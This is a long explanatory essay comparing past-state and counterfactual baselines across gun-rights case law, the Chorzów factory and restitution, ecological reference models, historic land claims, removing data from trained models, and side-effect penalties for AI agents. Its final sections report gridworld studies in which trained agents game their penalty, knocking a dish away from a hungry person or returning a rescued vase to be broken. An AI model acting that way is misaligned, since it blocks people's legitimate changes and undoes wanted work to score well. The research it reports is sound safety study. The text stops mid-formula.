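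Governments usually do this with analogues, which are old laws that resemble the new one. In *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026), the Supreme Court said judges should check how many places had the old law, how widely people accepted it, and whether it was "relevantly similar" to the modern law. The old law doesn't have to be a "historical twin". Similarity depends mainly on "how" each law restricts guns, such as by a ban or a licence, and "why" it does so.

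This partly answers Goodman, since the test names two respects in which the laws must be alike. But a judge still has to describe each "how" and "why", and can do so narrowly or broadly.

*United States v. Rahimi* (2024) concerned a federal law that disarms people under domestic-violence restraining orders. The founders had no such law, but they did have laws that made people who threatened others post a bond for good behaviour, and laws that punished people who went about armed to terrify the public. Eight justices found these similar enough to uphold the modern law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User*, they explained that a modern law need not "precisely match its historical precursors", because the amendment is not "trapped in amber", and that judges should look for the principles behind the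 old laws. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had written *Bruen*, applied the same test to the same laws and dissented.

The Supreme Court decided *United States v. Hemani* on 18 June 2026. Ali Hemani used marijuana a few times a week and kept a gun at home, and a federal law bans unlawful drug users from having guns. The government compared this ban to old laws that restricted "habitual drunkards". If those laws applied to anyone who regularly used intoxicants, they would cover Hemani. Justice Neil Gorsuch found that they applied to people whom drink had left unable to manage their own affairs. He noted that John Adams drank a tankard of hard cider with breakfast every day, and nobody thought he should be confined to a workhouse. All nine justices agreed that the prosecution could not go ahead.

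### Hawaii's law and the poachers

A week later, on 25 June, the justices split 6–3 in *Wolford*. Hawaii had apparently issued only four licences to carry a gun between 2000 and 2018. After *Bruen* it had to issue more, and in 2023 it made it a crime for licence holders to take a gun onto private property unless the owner had expressly agreed, in words or with a sign. At common law, anyone may enter an open shop unless the owner objects. Hawaii's law reversed this rule for people carrying guns, which mattered most where the owner had expressed no view.

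Hawaii relied mainly on colonial laws, such as a 1771 New Jersey law that forbade anyone to carry a gun on another person's land without written permission. That sounds almost identical to Hawaii's rule, but Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, found that such laws aimed to stop poaching. Poachers took the owner's game and their shots endangered people and livestock, while a customer with a concealed handgun does neither. The old laws also applied where there was game to hunt, and they hardly affected anyone's ability to defend themselves in daily life.

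The justices also disagreed about whether the old laws covered places like shops. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent cites a declaration that New Jersey's law would have covered taverns, blacksmiths and pharmacies. Alito doubted this, but assumed for the sake of argument that some of the "enclosed land" in the old laws was generally open to the public. He still found the old laws too different from the modern one. The result therefore depended less on the records than on how each justice described them.

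Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence addressed the level of generality. She rejected Hawaii's principle, that states may protect an owner's control over who enters, as too general because it didn't explain why the state had singled out guns. She also rejected a principle limited to "poaching" as too narrow, because legislators today face problems that earlier generations did not. She chose a principle in between, that states may pass focused rules for places where people are prone to misuse guns in a particular way. Hawaii's rule covered nearly all private property and, in her view, rested on a general dislike of guns in public.

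In a two-page dissent, Justice Elena Kagan found the "how" identical and the "why" close enough, since both sets of laws responded to the harm that people with guns can do on someone else's land. Jackson agreed and added the owner's right to keep people out. Jackson also argued that the case wasn't about guns. Everyone accepted that an owner can refuse entry to someone with a gun, and she thought property law should determine whether the owner's silence counts as consent.

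| Principle behind the old laws | Who relied on it | Hawaii's law |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping poachers | Jackson's account of the majority | Fails |
| Focused rules for places prone to a particular misuse of guns | Barrett | Fails |
| Preventing harm by armed people on others' land | Kagan, Jackson | Stands |
| Protecting an owner's control over who enters | Hawaii, Jackson | Stands |

Barrett's principle and Kagan's lead to different results, though both fit the colonial laws reasonably well. Barrett chose hers because the amendment would protect very little if a state could restrict guns almost everywhere on the grounds that most residents disapprove of them. That is a serious argument, but it is about what the right is for, so no document from 1771 could confirm or refute it.

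Alito acknowledged that the test "undeniably necessitates an exercise of judgment". He cited *Rahimi*, where the majority and the dissent used the same method and reached opposite results. He still considered the test far more disciplined than letting judges weigh costs and benefits.

### A tainted precedent

The analogue worded most like Hawaii's law was an 1865 Louisiana statute that made it unlawful to carry firearms "on the premises or plantations of any citizen" without the owner's consent. Alito gave it no weight because it was neither widespread nor widely accepted. He added that it belonged to the Black Codes, laws that Southern states passed after the Civil War to keep freed slaves in subjection, and that it left Black people defenceless against attack.

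Barrett explained that white landowners wanted freed people back on the plantations, and people who could hunt for food had less need of plantation wages. So even if Louisiana's statute worked the same way as Hawaii's, it had a different purpose.

Jackson called the Black Codes deplorable but asked which right the Louisiana statute had violated. Perhaps the state could lawfully have required everyone to get consent before taking a gun onto private land, and was wrong only to aim the rule at Black people. The statute would then have violated the Fourteenth Amendment's equality guarantee but would still be evidence of what the Second Amendment allows. She cited an 1866 order by General Daniel Sickles, who ended South Carolina's laws against gun possession by Black people. He affirmed the right of all loyal residents to bear arms, but in her reading, he did not think this right let people of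 any race take guns onto private land without consent.

She reasonably objected that the majority had given no rule for deciding which shameful laws to leave out, though she did not insist that judges accept the statute. Judges who discard every law with a bad motive may discard much of the law of the 1860s, but if they keep all of these laws, they let the victims' treatment define their descendants' rights. Restorers have a milder version of this problem. If a factory was illegally dumping waste in the lake in 1950, the waste belongs in an accurate record of that year but not in the restoration target.

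### 1791 or 1868

Fixing a text's meaning at its adoption doesn't settle which date to use for state gun laws, because two amendments are involved. The Second Amendment took effect in 1791 and limited only the federal government. The Fourteenth Amendment was ratified in 1868, and the Supreme Court later read it as applying most of the Bill of Rights to the states. So when a state restricts guns, judges could ask what the right meant to the public in either year.

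The Supreme Court has avoided choosing between the two dates. In *Hemani*, it left the question open because the government would have lost under either one. In *Wolford*, Barrett noted that the majority had again declined to resolve the question, and she agreed with that decision. Jackson also saw no need to resolve it, because she thought the laws from both periods supported Hawaii. The majority gave little weight to an 1893 Oregon law, which was too late for either date.

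The choice mattered in a case that the Second Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, decided on 18 May 2026. The court upheld New York's ban on guns in public parks, at least for urban parks. The majority treated both 1791 and 1868 as focal points. It relied on more than sixty local rules against carrying guns in parks, the earliest from the plans for Central Park in 1858. It had no comparable rules from the founding period, but explained that city parks of this kind barely existed then. It also warned against inferring much from the absence of a law, because legislators don't always go as far as the Constitution allows. Similarly, a fish survey that lists no mussels is weak evidence that mussels were absent, because it may not have looked for them.

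Judge Steven Menashi (2026) dissented from this part of the ruling in *Christian v. James*, arguing that there is relevant evidence from the founding period. Boston Common dates from 1634, and people strolled and held celebrations there. A Boston by-law printed in 1786 banned firing a gun on the Common except in self-defence, which suggests that people could carry one. Six of the thirteen original colonies required people to bring arms to church or to public assemblies. If Menashi is right, a judge has to choose between the two dates because they lead to opposite results.

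He picked 1791 because the Supreme Court has held that the right has the same scope against the states as against the federal government, and its scope against the federal government dates from 1791. The argument is valid, but equal scope alone doesn't select a date. Someone who thought the public of 1868 had redefined the right could start from the states and conclude that 1868 governs the federal government as well. Menashi cites the scholar Kurt Lash, who argues for going by what the people of 1868 meant when they barred states from abridging citizens' rights. He also cites scholars who suggest that those people may have meant to protect rights as they already stood, in which case even someone who chose 1868 would have to look to an earlier date.

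The judges also disagreed about what counts as a park. The majority argued that Boston Common was unlike a modern park because cattle and sheep grazed there until the 1830s. Menashi replied that the later parks were unlike modern ones too, since the same sets of rules banned musical instruments, flags and speeches. Even if the judges had agreed on a date, they would still have had to decide how closely a place must resemble Central Park to count as a park.

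### Objections and replies

The oldest objection to originalism is that it lets the dead govern the living. Nobody alive voted for the Bill of Rights, and neither did women or enslaved people at the time. In a 1986 essay that Menashi quotes, Brennan wrote that judges who keep to the values of 1789 turn "a blind eye to social progress". Originalists reply that the alternative is government by unelected judges, and that the living can amend the text. The second reply would be stronger if amending the text were easier. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the last one took effect in 1992.

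Some critics accept the aim but doubt judges can carry it out. Jackson wrote that judges can too easily oversimplify the past, both in choosing examples and in drawing conclusions from them. The checks in *Bruen* address part of this, because a judge who has to ask how many places had a law and how people received it can't base a decision on one convenient statute. The opposing parties also compile the historical record, so each side can look for what the other left out. These checks help establish which laws existed, but they do little about how a judge describes those laws, which was decisive in *Wolford*.

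For that reason, Jackson compared the *Bruen* test to a shell game, in which judges can always find another way to frame the old law or the new one. The vote in *Wolford* fits her suspicion, since the six justices appointed by Republican presidents voted one way and the three appointed by Democrats voted the other. But only one justice dissented in *Rahimi* and none in *Hemani*, so the method doesn't simply reproduce the justices' politics. Three cases are too few to measure how much it constrains them. The originalists' best reply is Alito's, that a judge who must point to old laws has less discretion than one who may weigh anything. This may well be true, but nobody in *Wolford* tested it.

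Constraint also differs from restraint, or deference, though the two are easy to confuse. Balkin (2016), in *judicial constraint judicial restraint*, explains that restraint means leaving contested questions to elected politicians, while constraint means acting consistently with the original meaning. A constrained judge may therefore strike down many laws. Jackson's complaint that the majority had blocked Hawaii's legislature is a charge of too little restraint. An originalist can agree that the majority blocked the legislature and still deny that it did anything wrong.

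The main rival to originalism is living constitutionalism, which *Originalism v Living Constitutionalism* (Solum, 2019) summarizes as the view that constitutional law can and should evolve as circumstances and values change. Its supporters can defend the phone ruling directly, by arguing that privacy now depends on phones. The drawback is that people get less warning of what the law will require. *The Fixation Thesis* observes that living constitutionalists could accept that the words have a fixed meaning and still hold that the legal rules built on them can change. The two camps would then disagree over how much judges may do in the construction zone.

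### Reading instructions to an AI

Fixation applies to instructions almost unchanged. If a programmer tells an agent on Thursday to keep a folder as it was on Tuesday, and the agent is still running two weeks later, "Tuesday" still means the Tuesday before she gave the instruction. If the agent recalculated the date on every run, its baseline would drift, as it did for the agent that tidied the customer database.

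The difference between meaning and expected application matters here too. For example, a company rule from 2015 might read, "Do not email customer lists to anyone outside the company." In 2026 an agent wants to upload a list to an outside analysis service. Nobody in 2015 had this in mind, and an upload is not an email. The agent may go ahead if the rule was about email, but not if it was about customers' privacy. If the rule was meant to keep large attachments from clogging the mail server, its author might even have preferred the upload. One extra sentence giving the reason would settle the matter, and writing it would take the author far less effort than a judge needs to recover the purpose of a law from 1771.

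Researchers have begun to borrow from law in this way. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues studied the kind of written principles that developers use to train and guide models. They found that different interpreters often applied the same principle differently. The interpreters' judgments became more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous principles or added instructions for interpreting them, similar to the standard rules courts use to read statutes. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't ensure that interpreters agree on the reading the author wanted.

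In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judged by the text, the company's explanations and the model's understanding of what the company broadly intends. This isn't strict originalism. An originalist judge would object to considering the company's broad intentions, since the move to public meaning was supposed to exclude intentions that were never written down.

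But the reasons for turning to public meaning are weaker here. Judges did so partly because a constitution has many authors, who disagreed and are now dead, and partly because the public needs to know what the law is. The programmer is one living person who can answer a message. If she typed "Tuesday" and meant Monday, an agent that holds her to the public meaning of "Tuesday" restores the wrong folder, and nobody benefits. Her intent is a better guide than her words, and what she wants now may be a better guide than either. The dead-hand objection doesn't apply either, because she can amend the instruction in a few seconds. Questions take up her time, so when an agent should ask them is a separate matter.

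The argument for fixed meaning applies again when other people rely on the instruction. If the company published its rule about customer lists, customers may have shared their details because of it. A manager who now tells the agent that the rule only ever meant email may be right about the original intent, but the customers couldn't have known that. The agent should follow the rule as customers would have read it, and leave it to the company to change the rule openly.

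## Restoring what was or what would have been

An agent can know which Tuesday the programmer meant and still not know what to restore. Suppose a faulty script scrambled half the files in her folder on Wednesday morning, and her colleague saved the report there afterward. "Restore" could mean returning the folder to its Tuesday state, without the report, or making it what it would be now if the script had never run, with the report included. People rarely notice this ambiguity because in most everyday cases nothing else has changed in the meantime.

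In the formula, b can be the actual state at the reference date, or it can be a counterfactual baseline, the state that would exist now if some event or action had not happened. The two differ by whatever would have changed anyway:

b(counterfactual) = b(past) + changes that would have happened anyway

Suppose heavier rain alone would have raised the hypothetical lake's phosphorus from 8 micrograms per litre in 1950 to 11 today. The actual level is now 40, so an agency has to remove 32 micrograms per litre to restore the lake of 1950, but only 29 to restore the lake as it would be today without pollution. The extra 3 micrograms are probably the most expensive to remove, and the agency would have to remove them every year because the rain keeps washing them in.

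A counterfactual baseline also needs something that a date doesn't supply, which is an event to remove from history. "1950" doesn't tell the agency whether to imagine away the sewage, the farms or the road that brought both. This matters for the 300 houses on the shore. If families came for the view, the unpolluted lake still has its houses. If they came to work at the fertiliser plant that polluted the water, it has few or none. So a counterfactual baseline protects later work only when that work didn't depend on the event in question. (Researchers in reinforcement learning remove the agent's own actions, which gives an inaction baseline.)

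### The factory at Chorzów

International lawyers have argued over the two readings for a century. In 1922 Poland took over a nitrate factory from two German companies. The factory was at Chorzów, in a region Poland had just gained from Germany. The Permanent Court of International Justice found the takeover unlawful. In its 1928 judgment on reparation, it held that Poland had to wipe out the consequences as far as possible and re-establish the situation that would, "in all probability, have existed if that act had not been committed".

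The judges then asked experts for the value of the factory on the day Poland took it, along with the profits or losses it would have made since. They also asked what it would have been worth in 1928 if the companies had kept it. That question covered two possibilities, that the factory had stayed much as it was or that it had expanded in line with the companies' other plants. The experts never finished, because Germany and Poland settled that November and the court closed the enquiry.

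The International Law Commission (1993), the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, instead defined restitution as restoring what was. Article 35 of its articles on State responsibility, completed in 2001, keeps this definition. A state that has broken international law must re-establish "the situation which existed before the wrongful act was committed", unless this is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit.

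In its commentary on the 1993 draft, the International Law Commission acknowledged that scholars were divided. It preferred to define restitution by the past state, partly because more scholars accepted that definition and partly because it requires only an assessment of facts, with no "theoretical reconstruction" of what would have happened. The Commission could adopt the narrower definition because the injured state is entitled to full reparation in any case. The owners get the factory back through restitution, and compensation covers the profits they lost in the meantime.

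One of the Commission's examples is the *Macedonian* case of 1863, in which King Leopold I of Belgium, acting as arbitrator, ordered Chile to return three-fifths of 70,400 piastres seized from an American, plus 6 per cent interest. Returning the 42,240 piastres restored the past state. The interest compensated the owner at a standard rate for going without the money, so the king didn't have to work out what the owner would have done with it.

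No standard rate of interest determines a factory's lost profits, so somebody still has to estimate them. But the owners can have the factory back before anyone agrees on the estimate, and if the estimate is wrong, one side loses some money, not the factory.

But compensation can only add to restitution. If the factory would have gone bankrupt in 1925, returning it leaves the companies better off than they would have been, and Article 35 doesn't require them to pay the difference. International law corrects for this in some cases where a state had the power to act but skipped a required step. Restitution then shouldn't give the injured state more than it would have had if the other state had taken that step. In 2010, for example, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had authorised a pulp mill on the river it shares with Argentina without first notifying Argentina, as a treaty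 required. The court declined to order the mill's removal for that breach. Restoring the riverbank would have treated the failure to notify as if Uruguay had had no right to build.

### Ecology's reference model

Ecologists can't compensate a lake for lost years, so those who care about what would have happened have to include it in the restoration target. The Society for Ecological Restoration does this with its reference model, which describes the ecosystem as it would be without the damage. In its 2019 standards, the Society notes that this need not be the historic state, because ecosystems change, and warns against using a reference model to hold an ecosystem at one point in time.

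Guerrero-Gatica and colleagues, also writing in 2019, held instead that the target should represent the ecosystem's original or historical condition, or its functions, before the disturbance. The word "baseline" is ambiguous too. The Society for Ecological Restoration points out that the Convention on Biological Diversity uses it for an ecosystem before degradation, while the society's own standards use it for the site at the start of the restoration work. An optimizer that took its baseline from a restoration plan and minimised the distance to it could preserve the damage.

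Restorers estimate the counterfactual by looking at several similar sites that have suffered little damage, much as medical researchers use a control group. They combine this with what they know of the past and present of the site being restored. If no such comparison sites survive, they infer the reference from the least-disturbed parts of the site, historical data and models of change. Any earlier damage to the comparison sites carries over into the estimate, as with the small West African forests that had already lost many of their birds.

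The standards also have to specify which past events the reference model leaves out. The model includes climate change, although people caused it, because the society expects it to be irreversible for the foreseeable future and treats it as part of the background. It also includes traditional land use. Europe's old hay meadows exist because people mowed them, and the society counts them as native ecosystems, so an end to mowing can itself be degradation. The reference model for a drained meadow therefore leaves out the drainage ditch but includes the mowing and the warmer summers. These choices are sensible, but they depend on a view of what counts as damage, and two teams with the same data could choose differently.

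How strictly to bind restorers is disputed. *On principles and standards* (2018), which discusses an earlier edition of the standards, describes how much flexibility to allow practitioners as a central challenge for such guidance. A counterfactual target gives practitioners a good deal of flexibility, because no survey can show what a lake would have been like if history had gone differently.

### Land taken in 1880

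Restorers can at least observe how undamaged meadows develop. With property, what would have happened depends on what people would have chosen, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether justice can rest on that. A hypothetical case helps to compare their arguments. In 1880, when land was plentiful, a government seized 1,000 hectares from a community of 200 people and sold most of it to settlers. Today 20,000 people live in a town on 400 of those hectares, farms cover another 400, and the state owns the remaining 200, a forest that contains the community's old burial ground. The community now has 2,000 members and wants redress.

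In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people justly own whatever they justly acquired from nature or justly received from a previous owner. When someone violates these rules, a principle of rectification uses the best estimate of what would have happened without the injustice, or a probability distribution over what might have happened, and requires society to bring about one of the resulting patterns of ownership. Nozick acknowledged that he knew of no thorough account of how to do this.

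For the community, the estimate depends on whether its members would have kept the land. If each of the roughly five generations since then had a 10 per cent chance of selling, the chance that the community would still own the land is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and its expected holding is 590 hectares. With a 30 per cent chance per generation, those figures fall to 17 per cent and about 170 hectares. Nobody has evidence to distinguish a 10 per cent chance from a 30 per cent one. The calculation also leaves out what the sellers would have done with the money.

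George Sher's "Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights" (1981) raises a problem that remains even if we know what would have happened. In one example, a promising student who would have become a rich lawyer is wrongly barred from law school. Much of that wealth would have come from years of work the student never did, so it is hard to see how the student could be entitled to all of it now. In the land case, a woman in the community might have owned a prosperous dairy farm today, but only because she, her parents and her grandparents would have worked on it. With each generation, more of the imagined wealth comes from work that nobody did and less from the land itself, so the claim weakens.

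An obvious objection is that she never ran the dairy because the government took the farm. Sher's argument is therefore strongest when the victims had comparable chances to build something else, and weak if the community spent those five generations on poor land without credit or schools.

Sher also considered whether the claimant would exist at all without the seizure. Her great-grandparents would have lived elsewhere and probably married other people. We can't work out what she would have owned from a counterfactual in which she is never born. But the community would still exist, so this problem is less serious for a claim that the community makes as a body.

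Jeremy Waldron went further in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), which discusses land taken from Māori in New Zealand. He doubted that there is a fact about what the owners would have done with the land. Perhaps they would have passed it to their children, or sold it at a fair price to an honest settler, who might then have lost it at poker. It isn't clear what would make one guess about such free choices correct. Waldron added that even a reliable prediction would lack authority, because a sale transfers property through the owner's actual agreement. Someone who correctly predicts that his neighbour would have sold him her car does not thereby own it.

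The first of these doubts is weaker than it seems, because courts regularly use averages to estimate what an injured child would have earned as an adult, even though that depends on a lifetime of free choices. In the land case, averages give between 170 and 590 hectares. That range is too wide to set a boundary, but it shows that the claim is worth something. The range would be narrower if the community's own law had forbidden selling land, since a sale would then have required people to change or break the law. The point about authority is harder to answer, but it is a stronger objection to redrawing property lines from a prediction than to paying money for a lost opportunity.

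The community can avoid the counterfactual by asking for the land itself. Its members never agreed to give it up, so on this view they still own it, and the wrong continues as long as others hold it. This is the past-state reading, and its advantage, as the Commission saw, is that it requires only the facts of 1880.

Waldron's best-known argument is against this claim. He imagined groups living on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way into another's waterhole, which is unjust because it has plenty of water at home. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except that one. The intruders now have a right to share it, because nobody may keep others from the only water, so their use of it is no longer unjust. Waldron called this supersession. Ownership is justified in particular circumstances, and when these change enough, so do people's entitlements.

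On the 1,000 hectares, supersession strongly supports the claim of the 20,000 townspeople, who have nowhere else to go. It may also support the farmers' claim, but it does little to support the state's ownership of the forest, because nobody needs the state to own it. Waldron also thought that claims to religious sites could be stronger than claims to land valued mainly for its economic use, which supports the community's claim to the burial ground. He argued that supersession is possible, not that it has happened in every country with a colonial past. Anyone who relies on it has to show that the present distribution is fair under current circumstances. If the 2,000 members of the community are poorer than their neighbours, changed circumstances may be a reason to give them more land.

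Critics object to the comparison with a drought because the drought was nobody's fault, whereas the government that seized the land also filled it with settlers. If that counts as a change of circumstances, a government can keep stolen land by building on it quickly. Waldron recognised this bad incentive, but people born in the town did nothing wrong and still need homes. The objection is therefore stronger against the government than against the residents, and the government can pay compensation without evicting anyone.

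A. John Simmons argued in "Historical Rights and Fair Shares" (1995) that a historical right can shrink without disappearing. As a population grows, the community's claim may shrink to a fair share, but it is still a claim to a share of that particular land. If a fair share is an equal share per person, the community's 2,000 members, out of 22,000 people, would get about 91 hectares, which the state could provide from the forest immediately. Simmons's view fits the example better than either full return or full supersession, although someone must still decide what share is fair, and equal division is only one option.

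Douglas Sanderson replied in "Against Supersession" (2011) that the suppression of Indigenous peoples' institutions was a deeper wrong than the loss of their land. A shortage of water may entitle the intruders to drink, but not to abolish the other group's council. In the example, the town would stay where it is and the community would regain some authority over how people use the surrounding land.

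### Removing data from a trained model

In one case, people can compute what would have happened. A developer trains a language model on a collection of text and later has to remove some of that text, perhaps because someone has a legal right to have their data deleted. The standard for success is a counterfactual baseline, the model the developer would have got by training on everything else. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating removal methods, calls removal exact if the result is statistically indistinguishable from a model trained only on the remaining data, and approximate if the two are only close.

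The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Even here, the answer to "what would have happened?" is a range of possibilities, as Nozick allowed. That range is computable because the definition holds everything else fixed. Without the deleted text, the developers might have bought other text or trained for longer, but the definition handles Waldron's question about free choices by stipulating that nobody would have chosen differently.

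Retraining a large model for every deletion request takes far too much computation. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2025) proposes a less demanding method called Model State Arithmetic, which uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training in case of a crash.

A developer could simply go back to a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted text. That would restore the past state, but the model would lose everything it had learned since. The method instead uses the checkpoint to measure what the text did. The developer takes the old checkpoint, with weights θ₀ (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), and trains it briefly on the unwanted text alone, which gives new weights θ₁. The difference, θ₁ − θ₀, is an estimate of the text's effect. The developer then subtracts it from the final model:

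θ(cleaned) = θ(final) − α · (θ₁ − θ₀)

Here α sets how much to subtract. An optional term adds back the effect of a sample of text that the model should keep. The checkpoint matters because a model that has already absorbed the text gives a less precise measurement of what the text changed.

Rezaei and colleagues could check their results because they also trained the counterfactual models, which they call ideal models. In one test, they trained a Llama model on false statements about well-known people and places. Its accuracy on 1,051 questions about those people and places fell from 64.80 to 44.31 per cent. Their method raised it to 63.95 per cent, recovering about 96 per cent of the loss, while the best competing method recovered about 24 per cent. However, this test doesn't separate the two readings of "restore". The model learned nothing else after the false statements, so the ideal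 model is the same as the model before it was trained on them, and reloading that earlier copy would have restored accuracy to 64.80 per cent.

Another test does separate them. The researchers trained a model called OLMo on facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to remove 20 of them. The old checkpoint is no substitute here because it knows nothing about the other 180. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest to the true one, the ideal model's or a wrong one:

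| Model | Avoids the true answer on removed authors | Matches the ideal model on removed authors | Keeps its knowledge of the other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Checkpoint saved just before the authors | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| Checkpoint saved about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| RMU, a rival method | 92% | 8% | 94% |
| Ideal model | 99% | 99% | 100% |

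RMU looks best if the goal is only to forget. But a model trained with RMU often refuses to answer questions about the removed authors, whereas a model that had never read about them would have guessed. Rezaei and colleagues note that a refusal can itself reveal that the model once had the data. The checkpoint method comes much closer to the counterfactual, although its answers still match the ideal model's less than half the time.

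That 42 per cent probably understates how well the method works. The ideal model has no information about the removed authors either, so its answers are guesses, and it matters little whether a cleaned model wrongly says that someone's father was a baker or a dentist. The ideal model's 99 per cent seems to come from comparing it with its own answers. A fairer ceiling would be how often two ideal models from separate training runs agree, which the paper doesn't report.

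The checkpoint's age also matters. With the false statements, the earliest checkpoint did nearly as well as the latest, but with the invented authors, the model lost much of what it was supposed to keep when the earliest checkpoint was used. *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*, an announcement from TRAILS, a research institute to which one of the researchers belongs, describes the method as effective even with checkpoints from very early in training, which is true for the false statements but not for the invented authors.

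Removal can also go too far. When Rezaei and colleagues removed 4 books from a model trained on 29, they measured whether an outsider could tell that the model had been trained on them. On a scale where the ideal model scores 0 and the untreated model −100, the latest checkpoint scored about 15 and the earliest 56. The positive scores mean that the cleaned model predicted the books less well than a model that had never seen them would, which is also a trace of the original training.

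In the test most like a real restoration, the researchers trained a smaller Llama model on material about the invented authors and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text, so that the unwanted material was not the last thing it learned. With a checkpoint saved before both stages of training, the cleaned model avoided the true answers 83 per cent of the time, the same as the ideal model, and matched the ideal model's answers 45 per cent of the time. With a checkpoint saved between the two stages, it avoided the true answers 73 per cent of the time. A company that uses the method to avoid the cost of retraining won't have an ideal model for comparison, so it would have to judge its result by indirect signs, such as whether the model still recognises the deleted text.

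## How the baseline changes a trained agent's behaviour

To remove the influence of a text from a trained model, developers estimate the model they would have had without training on that text. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups of AI safety researchers applied a similar idea to agents. They asked what the world would look like if the agent had done nothing, and tested how agents behave when their reward depends on the answer.

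The researchers trained the agents by reinforcement learning. Over thousands of attempts, an agent trained this way learns to take the actions that bring the most total reward, so it ignores any harm that the reward leaves out.

The researchers used an impact penalty to discourage such harm without listing every kind. The penalty subtracts λ · d(sₜ, bₜ) from the task reward at each step t. As before, λ weights the distance d between the present state sₜ and the baseline bₜ.

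An impact penalty is a weak restoration goal. The agent has another job, but at every step it scores better if the world is closer to the baseline. The test worlds, unlike a real lake, were small enough that researchers could change the baseline and keep everything else the same.

### Three baselines

Most of this work used one of three baselines, where s₀ is the state in which the agent starts:

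| Baseline | The state bₜ used for comparison at step t |
|---|---|
| Starting-state | s₀ |
| Inaction | The state that follows from s₀ if the agent does nothing for t steps |
| Stepwise inaction | The state that follows from sₜ₋₁ if the agent does nothing for one step |

Suppose an agent starts work on a folder of ten files. It deletes one on Monday, a colleague adds a report on Tuesday, and the agent deletes another of the original files on Wednesday, which leaves nine. The starting-state baseline is the original ten files. The inaction baseline is eleven files, the original ten plus the report. The stepwise inaction baseline is the folder as it would be without Wednesday's deletion, so it has ten files, including the report but not the file deleted on Monday.

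Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise version in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They pointed out that each baseline rests on an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. A designer who uses a starting-state baseline assumes that the world was in good order when the agent arrived. One who uses an inaction baseline assumes that the world would put itself in good order without the agent, and one who uses the stepwise version assumes that people and natural processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

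### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared the three baselines in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

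Once the person has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state. Agents with a starting-state baseline therefore knocked the dish off the belt to stop the person eating it. This is called interference: an agent blocks changes it did not cause because they move the world away from the baseline. With either of the other baselines, the person eats the sushi in the comparison state too, so agents gained nothing by stopping the meal and left the dish alone.

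On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to touch the dish and mostly didn't. Adding a safety penalty that used a starting-state baseline and either of the two more refined distance measures lowered the score to 0.

In the Vase world, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The inaction baseline causes a problem here because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the agent loses points for every step it stays intact. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and 18 steps remain. An agent that rescues the vase and then does nothing ends with 50 − 18 = 32 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps after the rescue, it ends with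 50 − 3 = 47.

In the experiment, agents with most versions of this penalty put the vase back. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes effects, including wanted effects of its own task, to return to the baseline. The starting-state baseline avoids the problem because the vase was intact at the start. The stepwise baseline avoids it because the agent is penalized only on the step when it takes the vase off, since doing nothing after that leaves the vase intact.

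The starting-state baseline fails when other people legitimately change things, and the inaction baseline when the task is to change what would otherwise happen. Restoration usually involves both. For example, the lake agency has to change what would happen to the phosphorus while families by the shore keep building and repairing their houses.

### Measuring the distance

The simplest distance measure in these experiments was unreachability, which measures how hard it would be to get from the current state s back to the baseline b. If the agent needs at least n steps to get from state x to state y, the reachability R(x; y) is γⁿ, where γ is a number such as 0.99. If it can never get there, R is 0. Unreachability is 1 − R(s; b). If γ is 1, only irreversible changes count.

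Unreachability gives the maximum penalty after one irreversible change, so an agent that has to break one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. The researchers tested this in the Box world, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side, where the agent can still move it. The agent can't return exactly to the starting state after either push, because even if it pushes the box back, the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box. Unreachability therefore penalized both pushes equally, and the agent took the shorter route and trapped the box.

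Relative reachability fixes this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. For a small calculation, take a room with two vases that nobody can repair, ignore where the agent stands, and set γ to 1. The room has four possible states, and all four are reachable while both vases are intact:

| What the agent does | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Unreachability penalty |
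|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks one vase | 2 | (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Breaks both vases | 1 | (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 | 1 |

The penalty now grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. With a hundred vases, breaking the first still rules out half of all possible states and adds 0.5 to the penalty, so breaking the other 99 adds slightly less in total than breaking the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. The lake agency would also have to choose these weights.

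Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's method, attainable utility preservation, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The penalty is the change in how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty for action a = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

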